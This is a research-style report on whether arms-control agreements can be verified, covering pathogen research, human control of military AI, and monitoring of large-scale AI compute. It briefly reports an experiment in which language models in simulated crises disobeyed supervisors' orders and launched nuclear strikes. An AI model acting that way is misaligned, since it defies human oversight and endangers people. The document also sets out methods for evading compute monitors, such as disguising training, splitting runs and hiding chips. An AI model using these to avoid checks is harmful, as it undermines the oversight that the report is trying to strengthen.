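The smallpox arrangements come closest to such a limit. The American and Russian laboratories submit their proposed research to a WHO committee, and WHO teams inspect the laboratories for safety. This is a rare case of two rivals letting outsiders review some of their most sensitive biology. It works partly because the rule covers one virus at two sites. But the inspectors visit only those sites, so they could not find a secret stock elsewhere. The Soviet Union, for example, worked on smallpox at Koltsovo while its authorized stock was in Moscow.

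National rules differ in what they cover. American controls on research that makes pathogens more dangerous have mostly been conditions on federal funding, so a privately funded laboratory could fall outside many of them. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding for it at home until officials had written a new policy.

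China's biosecurity law, in force since 2021, covers biotechnology research regardless of who funds it. It sorts research by risk and requires approval or registration for work in the higher categories. As written, the law is broader than the American approach, but foreign governments have few ways to check how Chinese officials apply it. Even if both countries followed their own rules, one could allow an experiment that the other prohibited.

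Rivals would therefore need a shared definition that inspectors could apply.

| What the limit would have to name | Work that makes pathogens more dangerous | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | A list of pathogens, or a definition that also covers new ones | Any mirror-image cell that can reproduce |
| Forbidden act | Trying to produce a more dangerous pathogen, or only succeeding | Creating the cell, or also certain steps towards it |
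| Exceptions | Some vaccine research and the study of natural outbreaks | Perhaps none for whole cells, but some for mirror-image molecules used in medicine |
| Evidence | Project approvals, laboratory records and stored samples | Funding, purchases of specialized materials and stored samples |

It is especially hard to define what an agreement should forbid in pathogen research. Scientists do not always know beforehand what an experiment will produce, and inspectors cannot measure what a scientist expected. If an agreement restricted only results, a state could run the experiment and call a dangerous outcome an accident.

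One way around this would be to require each state to license certain kinds of project and declare the licences. Any unlicensed work of those kinds would be a violation. Inspectors could then check projects against the declared licences, much as they checked the identifying numbers on New START missiles. A government could still license a weapons project under a false description, but inspectors could compare that description with the laboratory's equipment, samples and records.

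The definition would also have to keep up with the science. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures under the treaty must cover threats to agriculture and materiel, as well as those involving AI. At the August session, the chairman mentioned recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. The working group's draft includes a scientific advisory body, with a smaller committee of up to 25 experts, that could identify gaps in the definition. But the parties disagree about whether they should be able to take decisions at their annual meetings or only at the review conferences, which are five years apart.

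Mirror life may be the easier of the two to ban. No state would have to give up an existing weapon or a large industry, and an organism that might also infect the attacker's own people has little obvious military value. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat should be small, so a deal could survive with fairly weak monitoring. But until someone comes close to making a mirror cell, inspectors could look only for the early steps, some of which are also used in ordinary drug research.

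## Can a promise of human control over weapons be checked?

Twice since 2024, the American government has announced that China agrees with it about keeping humans in control of military AI. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to 'no AI control over nuclear weapons'* (2024) reports that China's own summary repeated the nuclear commitment.

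The later promise is much broader, but so far only the American side has described it. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone strike on one truck, but the other two probably would not, since few people would call that a major operation.

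In the vaguer official account from China's Xinhua news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI risks together and always keep AI under human control. Xinhua attributes this view to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Bessent may still be right, because leaders often discuss more than their governments publish. But if the United States ever accused China of breaking the promise, China could answer that it had never published one.

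Neither government has said how anyone would check either promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that they have not even explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to create such a channel. If they do, they could raise the question there.

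### The talks in Geneva

Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, as the BWC working group does.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

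The parties held a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the opening with a dispute over observers' rights. Russia had used the same tactic in the BWC talks a year earlier. Most participating governments backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number of supporters at 98, though Jurist reports that some of those states were only open to the idea.

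*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

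The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Løvold reports that both countries weakened the text throughout the week. The experts already had a mandate to work on an instrument whose legal status was undecided, so the Swiss ambassador who presided was generous in calling the result a "significant step forward".

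Verification does not seem to have been an issue. Neither Jurist's report nor Løvold's detailed account of the bargaining mentions it, though delegates may have raised it behind closed doors. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) had already found it striking how small a part the subject played in the debate compared with earlier arms control talks. Governments that cannot agree to negotiate have little reason to argue about inspections, but they risk spending two years drafting a rule before asking whether anyone could check it.

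### One drone, two kinds of control

About 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and about 30 built their own. Usually, a human operator watches the drone's video and decides what to attack. But some drones can find targets, follow them and rank them by importance. If such a drone needs only a "go" signal to fire, its owner could make it fully autonomous by changing a software setting.

A drone would look the same if software replaced a person in choosing its targets. Inspectors at Votkinsk could identify a banned missile by measuring it, but no measurement of a drone's body would show who or what chooses its targets.

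Inspectors could ask to read the software instead. Altmann expects armed forces to refuse, because the code would reveal how the weapon fights. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing wrong, they could load a different version the next day. Inspectors also might not understand what they read, because modern AI systems learn from data and engineers cannot reliably work out what one will do by examining its internal calculations. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that research on this problem is not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

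For these reasons, an American government commission on AI called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It still recommended looking for technical solutions, and researchers have proposed several.

### Sealing a record of every attack

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann are physicists who belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for a ban. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, accept that nobody can prove a drone has no autonomous mode. They propose checking afterwards whether a human controlled each attack. Altmann's 2024 article updates the scheme, which would work like this:

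1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a short code called a hash, which works like a fingerprint. It stores the hash and the time in a "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone.
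3. The control station immediately sends its code to a second glass box on the drone. This shows that the two were in contact at the time of the attack.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure connection. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the organisation chooses some attacks, either at random or because another state has raised doubts, and asks for the full records.

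The organisation then computes the hash of each record it receives. Write H for the hash function, t₁ for the time of the operator's command and t₂ for the time the drone fired. The record passes if:

**H(record received) = code stored at the time, and t₁ < t₂**

Changing one frame of the video would produce a completely different code. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. If it works as designed, the chance that an altered file would produce the same code is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Researchers have found weaknesses in older hash functions, so a treaty would need a procedure for replacing the one it uses.

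During the fighting, outsiders would see only codes and times. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a spy who stole the whole collection would get nothing but "strings of gibberish". This seems too optimistic, because the times would show how many attacks a state had made and when. A rival could use that to estimate how fast its enemy was using up weapons. The state could reduce the risk by handing over the codes later, but that would give it more time to tamper with the glass boxes.

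Random checks could expose widespread cheating. Suppose a state makes 10,000 recorded attacks in a year, and its drones choose the target themselves in 100 of them. Inspectors who examined 100 records at random would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one of these attacks, and with 300 records the chance would be about 95%. The inspectors would still have to recognise that something was wrong with the record.

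Checking such a promise could be difficult, because a hash proves only that nobody changed a record after sealing it. A state could seal a false record. For example, it could let software choose the target and have a soldier press a button just before the drone fires. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove a particular person gave a command, and Altmann says ways of cheating still need systematic study. Inspectors might find clues outside the records, such as drones that react faster than a human could, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

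The scheme would also miss any drone without a glass box. States would have to register all remotely operated weapons, but a state could keep unregistered ones in reserve, much as Moscow's allies kept SS-23 missiles that were not on any list.

Timing is a more serious weakness. A state could obey the rule for years, then switch its weapons to autonomous mode on the first day of a major war. Every record up to then would be genuine. Altmann expects inspectors to wait months, perhaps a year, for the data, so they might prove the violation only after the war had been decided. The scheme would therefore fail the usual American test of adequate verification and do little to reassure generals who worry about that first day.

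Radio jamming creates another problem. Each attack needs a working connection between the operator and the drone, but Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* explains that armed forces want autonomy partly so that their weapons can fight without one. Under the ban, a drone that lost contact could not attack, so the temptation to cheat would be strongest in heavy fighting, when inspectors would be least able to visit. Drones that destroy themselves in an attack would depend on the connection even more, because they would have to send their records back before impact.

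The scheme is more promising for settling accusations about particular attacks. A state falsely accused of breaking the rules could release its sealed record of the attack in its defence. Altmann suggests that states could try this before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. He expects the extra cost to be small, because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. But they may be less willing to hand over the recordings, since a video that proves human control could also be evidence of a war crime.

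### Opening part of the software

In *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) is more hopeful about inspecting weapons in advance. A drone contains many separate systems, such as navigation, fuel, communications and weapons, and Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors do not need to see them all.

The parties would agree to let inspectors examine only the components that control the use of force, called "verification zones". Inspectors could not enter the rest, called "quarantine zones", and would assume they contained AI. For an armed drone, inspectors would read the code that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. The drone would pass if commands to fire could come only from a human operator through systems the inspectors had seen, and fail if any could come from a quarantine zone.

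Engineers could make human control easier to check by routing all commands to the weapon through one small program, called a checkpoint. The checkpoint might accept target coordinates from an AI system but block an order to fire unless it came from a human operator. The program could be short enough for inspectors to understand, and the owner could keep the weapon's navigation and target recognition software secret.

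Mittelsteadt acknowledges that few existing weapons would fit this design. Their systems are closely connected, and sending every command through one point could slow them down. Showing a rival the code that releases a weapon could also help the rival block or hijack the weapon.

The zones would not show whether the code had changed since the last visit, so Mittelsteadt suggests other checks to go with them.

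| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays secret | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for AI chips | Whether the weapon system contains such a chip or connects to one | The software | AI running on ordinary processors, especially in small drones |
| Hashing the code | Whether the code has changed since the last inspection | The code itself | Whether a change was a harmless update or a new autonomous mode |
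| Scrambling the code | Whether a working but unreadable copy has changed | How the code works, unless someone unscrambles it | Whether the original code obeyed the rules |
| Measuring radiation from the electronics | Whether the computer is running unfamiliar code | Most of the code | Changes hidden by jamming, power lines or worn parts |

Some of these methods are a long way from practical use. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate that an expert would need about a day to unscramble code protected by the best methods then available. The evidence for the radiation sensor is stronger. In Pentagon-funded research, malicious software was detected from a device's emissions more than 99% of the time. But those tests were for malware, and nobody has shown that a sensor could do as well on a drone flying through enemy jamming.

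Hashing is the most practical of the four, but it works best on software that rarely changes. In wartime, engineers may update a drone's software every few weeks to cope with new jamming. Each update would change the hash, and inspectors would have to read the open parts of the code again before vouching for the new version.

Altmann and Mittelsteadt seem to disagree about whether inspectors can check a weapon in advance mostly because they describe different situations. For a drone in a peacetime hangar, open zones and a stored hash could give inspectors reasonable confidence that it needed a human command to fire. Once a war began, the owner could replace the software or the whole weapon-release system, and only a record made during the attack could show what had happened.

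### Watching tests and counting visible features

Both approaches require access to the weapon or its data. Gubrud and Altmann also see some hope in observation from outside, because an army would need to test a powerful autonomous weapon extensively before relying on it. A large programme involving many drones, crews and test ranges would be hard to hide. Their shorter paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argues that national intelligence should reveal any programme big enough to pose a major strategic threat.

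States could also invite one another to observe exercises. European states already do this for conventional forces under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures. Observers would see how many drones took part, how they moved and how quickly they reacted, while the host kept its software secret.

Observing a test can more easily show that a drone programme exists than whether a human controls the drones. A swarm might fly without radio signals, which would suggest autonomy, but the state running the test could broadcast dummy signals to hide this. Developers can also do much of their testing in computer simulations. A country at war could test an autonomous mode in real attacks, to which it would not invite observers. Altmann notes that early autonomous weapons may already have been used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023.

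A limit on things inspectors can see would be much easier to check. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, guns, and attachment points for weapons under the wings. They would not need to see any software, because the ban would apply whether a human or a computer was in control. The interwar naval treaties and SALT I took the same approach.

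But the ban would also cover remotely operated drones, and Altmann accepts that this is unrealistic because too many countries have them. It would also be hard to apply to small drones. A soldier can attach a grenade to a commercial drone in minutes, so an inspector who found a warehouse of unarmed drones would learn little about how they would be used.

A limit on the number of large armed drones would be more realistic than a promise of human control. States could declare the number, size and appearance of each type, as European states did for tanks and artillery under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The limit would reduce the damage a state could do by switching its fleet to autonomous control, even though inspectors would never know whether the drones had an autonomous mode. It would not cover small, cheap drones, which could be the most dangerous kind when used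 in a swarm.

### Approving a target and judging it

A human can take part in an attack without understanding much about it. An operator might study a video of a building, compare it with recent photographs and reject the building as a target. Another might see a box around the same building, read the word "military" and press a button two seconds later. In Bessent's terms, both cases would involve a human.

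American policy has long been unclear about what a human operator must do to control a weapon. A Pentagon directive that Gubrud and Altmann examined in 2013 allowed a "semi-autonomous" weapon to suggest targets as long as a human operator selected them. They point out that its definition of selecting left open whether the operator could just say "go" when the machine suggested only one target.

They propose a much stricter standard. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians and weigh the harm to civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator would also have to take two deliberate actions, one to select the target and another to attack it. This would rule out many current military uses of AI, since AI's main attraction is that it can sort through more images and reports than people can.

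An American air strike on a school shows how difficult the distinction is to apply. In the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

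Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

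Almost nine months after the strike, the public still had no official account of AI's part in it, even though the United States had all the records and witnesses. The company that supplied the model did not know what part AI had played. Foreign inspectors would start with far less evidence than the United States had. Even if the Pentagon knows the answer, its silence shows how reluctant a government may be to release such evidence.

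An investigator could not tell from the pace of the strikes alone whether people had judged each target carefully. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams had worked around the clock, each could have spent 72 minutes on a target. The investigator would need to know how many people reviewed each target, what they saw and how long they took.

Sealed records could answer some of these questions, but Gubrud and Altmann designed theirs for remotely operated weapons, so they would not cover a target that AI had helped choose for a crewed aircraft. To judge a case like Minab, investigators would need to trace the target back to the original photographs and reports, through every program and analyst that handled them. They would need access to the state's intelligence system, which is far more secret than its drones.

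Inspectors could perhaps look for signs of poor judgement in operators' records. If operators spent only a few seconds on each target and never rejected one, they were probably not judging much. But a high approval rate can also mean that the software is accurate, and an army could tell its operators to wait 30 seconds before approving a target. A better test would be to slip false targets into exercises and count how many the operators rejected. Armed forces would have good reason to run this test for themselves, but they would be much less willing to share the results, which would show a rival how easily it could fool their operators.

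The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons has the same gap. The Pentagon plans a new command network that would use AI to organise and analyse incoming information for commanders, and Fujimoto and Benz note that these plans also cover nuclear command and communications. A president could keep the promise by personally ordering a nuclear strike, even if a faulty AI system had produced the warning of an enemy attack. Inspectors could not check the order or the warning without entering some of a nuclear state's most secret systems.

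### Promises without inspectors

Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some weapons bans that nobody verifies, such as those on bullets that expand inside the body, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and lasers designed to blind. They argue that even an unverified promise to give up fully autonomous weapons would set a standard and gain time to work out more detailed limits. National laws could also require soldiers to report violations, and private organisations could help watch for them, as they do under the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs.

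This case is fairly strong for the nuclear promise. No leader has an obvious reason to let a computer start a nuclear war, so a state gives up little by keeping its word. Tests of AI models give leaders another reason for caution. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which 12 language models were put in simulated crises, and models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now out of date and newer ones may have improved, but few governments would want to test that in a real crisis.

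The comparison with bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets is much weaker for ordinary weapons, because those banned weapons offer little that an army cannot get in other ways. An autonomous drone can react in a fraction of a second, while an operator has to wait for the video, think and send a command. Altmann argues that this delay could mean losing the target or the drone against an equal opponent. A state that kept its promise could lose battles to one that did not, and even an honest government might secretly prepare an autonomous mode because it feared its rival had one.

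The BWC shows the risk of assuming that a rival sees little to gain from cheating. Countries may also reconsider a ban when they feel more threatened. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they might need landmines again and left the treaty banning them. They left openly, which suggests that the norm still influenced them. However, a government could switch its drones to autonomous control without leaving any treaty or telling anyone.

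## Can a rival's large-scale AI computing be monitored?

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on specialised chips and the data centres that house them, because data and algorithms fit on a portable drive. Training, the stage in which a model learns from data, requires a building full of these chips for the largest AI models, and the biggest runs occupy thousands of them for months. A government needs only a software update to switch a drone to autonomous control.

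AI chips depend on very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Large data centres also stand out. A site with 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts, enough for several thousand homes, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

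### Following one agreement through

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. If the limit were 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure also used in California's AI safety law, any larger undeclared run would be a violation.

An H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and perhaps reaches 40% of that during training. At that lower rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 32,000 H100s for 90 days and draw about 32 megawatts. These are rough figures, and newer chips need less power for the same work.

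Verification would start with each side declaring how many AI chips it had and where. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments could start doing this immediately, because it requires access more than new technology. Factories would report each new chip, and inspectors would track it to a declared site. China has its own AI chip companies, such as Huawei, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

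Chips sold before the agreement are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners. If inspectors missed 3% of the Chinese chips, about 34,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for a secret run above the limit.

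Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. They would probably find a 32-megawatt site. A government could try to avoid detection by training a model on about 8,000 chips for a year, though the model might be out of date by the time it was finished.

A government could also divide a run among several small sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately assumes that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

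At each declared site, the operator would keep a record of what its chips did. Inspectors would then try to show that the unexplained chip time was too short for a run above the limit, a method called compute accounting. The largest run the operator could have hidden is:

**(1 − v) × N × s × T**

Here N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each performs per second, T is the time in seconds, and v is the share of chip time that inspectors have verified. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so inspectors would have to verify at least 68% of its chip time to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶. If a government could spread the run across all 1.1 million Chinese chips, inspectors would have to verify about 97% of the total chip time.

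Inspectors would check that the records were accurate by choosing some at random and having the work re-run. During training, the operator would save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies, repeat the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matched the later one. AI computations do not always give exactly the same result when repeated, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

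Choosing enough records is the easy part, since random checks work well against large-scale cheating. In the 100,000-chip data centre, a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 32% of the chip time over 90 days. If the same share of records were false as a result, eight random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of including a false record even if only one in a thousand were false.

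People who worked on a secret run might also report it. The agreement could give them a confidential way to contact inspectors and forbid governments from punishing them. This needs no new technology, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that its success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on insiders to expose violations. Suppose it had 30,000 staff and nobody exposed it until Vladimir Pasechnik defected, 14 years after the BWC took effect. At that rate, a team of 500 people working for a year would have about a 0.1% chance of producing a defector. The real chance is probably higher, because AI engineers can travel and change jobs more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could. But a promise of legal protection would do little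 for someone who feared the security services.

### How soon could this work?

The reports by Scher and Thiergart, Baker and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues cover much the same methods but differ on how soon governments could rely on them.

Baker and colleagues organise the methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected. But sensors and data taps can only monitor chips that inspectors have found. If a state hid chips before the agreement began, inspectors would depend mostly on the three layers that rely on people to find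 them.

| Report | What governments could do now | What needs more work | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspect data centres, count chips, install cameras | Most other methods, including secure re-running of declared work | Years for most methods; under two years to design and test one kind of secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Set up whistleblower programmes, interview staff, use national intelligence | Chip features, data taps and sensors that a determined state could not get round | "Eventually", if research makes significant progress |
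| Harack and colleagues | Verify agreements to pool AI resources | Rules about what data centres compute | Perhaps several months for devices outside the chips; within five years of serious effort for the whole system |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues' estimate of "several months" is for devices placed outside the AI chips, and it assumes a focused effort. Adding new features inside the chips would take years, because companies would have to redesign the chips and then make enough of them to matter. Rivals might also distrust the new chips, since nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

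The clearest disagreement is over whether whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective, Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, and Harack and colleagues advise against making an agreement depend on them. The Soviet precedent supports the more cautious view.

All these timetables also assume that governments want the system and pay for it. Small research teams ran the main published tests of 2026 on one chip at a time, so the five years of serious effort have probably not started.

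### Tests on a single chip

Scher and Thiergart expected that inspectors would struggle to tell what a chip was doing from its power use if a state was trying to disguise the work. Two experiments in 2026 give some reason to be more optimistic.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current while the chip trained AI models, ran finished models, and did 25 other things, including sitting idle. From five seconds of signal, their software could distinguish training, running finished models, and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

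They then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, preparing the software on three at a time and testing it on the fourth. The software detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheater would need more chips or time.

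Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor using only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar and inspectors would not have to anticipate every way of disguising forbidden work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

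But the monitor needed a recording of only the permitted work for comparison. If the operator secretly ran training while inspectors made this recording, the monitor could miss later training and show no sign of a fault. Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this would not expose every bad recording.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving strangely at once, since a large run needs many chips working together, but neither experiment tested this approach.

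Cankaya and colleagues have designed, but not yet built, a device for a whole data centre. It would sit on every data cable connecting the site to the outside and produce a hash of everything that passed through, much like the sealed records proposed for drones. Inspectors could later require the operator to hand over the data behind any hash for checking.

This gateway would make it difficult to send a secretly trained model out without leaving a record. It would not prevent the training itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

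### Checking work that inspectors may not see

No AI company or army will want to show its models and code to a rival's inspectors. Harack and colleagues would have the two governments jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, where computers could check the work without showing it to either side's inspectors. A check would go roughly like this:

1. Equipment in the operator's data centre produces hashes of the data, code and models as the chips use them. The inspectors receive only the hashes.
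2. The inspectors choose a piece of work to check.
3. The operator sends the original material to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the hashes, then run tests on it, such as repeating part of the training and counting the operations.
5. The inspectors learn only the result, such as whether the run was above the limit.

Some AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run a program they have both approved without either seeing the other's data. Harack and colleagues think these features could allow monitoring to start fairly quickly. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, and they call a data centre trusted by both sides "a tall order".

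The inspectors' equipment could also be used to spy on the operator. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that it consists only of hashes. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

Power sensors are riskier. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and even its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Their own detector worked almost as well with only one in 256 of its measurements. Inspectors could therefore agree to use slower sensors, which would probably reveal less, but someone would have to test how much less they reveal.

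Even a cooperative host may want to keep much of what inspectors find secret. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. An inspectorate could work the same way, but Washington and Beijing would then have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

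### Classified data centres and small weapons

An intelligence agency could use the same chips to translate intercepted messages one week and train a large model the next. The agreement would require it to declare only the training run. Inspectors would not need to know what either job was for, but they would need a way to measure both, and even the location and size of a classified data centre may be secret.

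If the agreement left out classified sites altogether, they would be the obvious place to cheat. It might be better to exempt a fixed number of chips. A military could use these for whatever it liked and would have to reveal only how many it had. With 3,000 H100s, it would need about two and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

The two sides would still need to prevent a military from connecting its exempt chips to other chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The connection would be fast enough to send a model's answers but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see how the chips are wired, but not the code they run.

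Harack and colleagues propose other ways to make inspection tolerable. Governments could avoid putting AI chips in the same building as other sensitive equipment, and could delay checks until the information they revealed was less useful to an enemy. Researchers could also study whether inspectors could check and seal a data centre built into shipping containers before the military moved it to a secret location. These would all be harder than exempting a small number of chips, but they could cover much larger military sites.

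None of this would do much to limit ordinary weapons software. Eight H100s running for a week perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a fifty-thousandth of the limit. That is plenty to train a small image-recognition model for a drone, and the finished model can run on a chip inside the weapon. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. An agreement on large training runs could cover the general-purpose models that armed forces use for planning, intelligence and cyber operations, but it could not replace limits on autonomous weapons.

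### When good models need less compute

A limit of 10²⁶ operations already looks too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than that, many with considerably fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Under the imagined agreement, the United States would not have had to declare most of Anthropic's new models.

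backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest released models, called Fable, had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that matching the first of them with the latest algorithms would still take about 10²⁶. Anthropic has not said how much each model used, so this is only an informed guess.

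The limit may also stay useful longer against a small secret project than against a leading company, because many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). But a 10²⁶ limit would still be inadequate, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were already below it.

The simplest response is to lower the limit. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators set it at 10²⁵ operations. But this tenfold cut would make almost every part of monitoring harder for rival states.

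| | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed to reach the limit in 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Power they would draw | 32 megawatts | 3 megawatts |
| Would satellites reliably find the site? | Yes | No |
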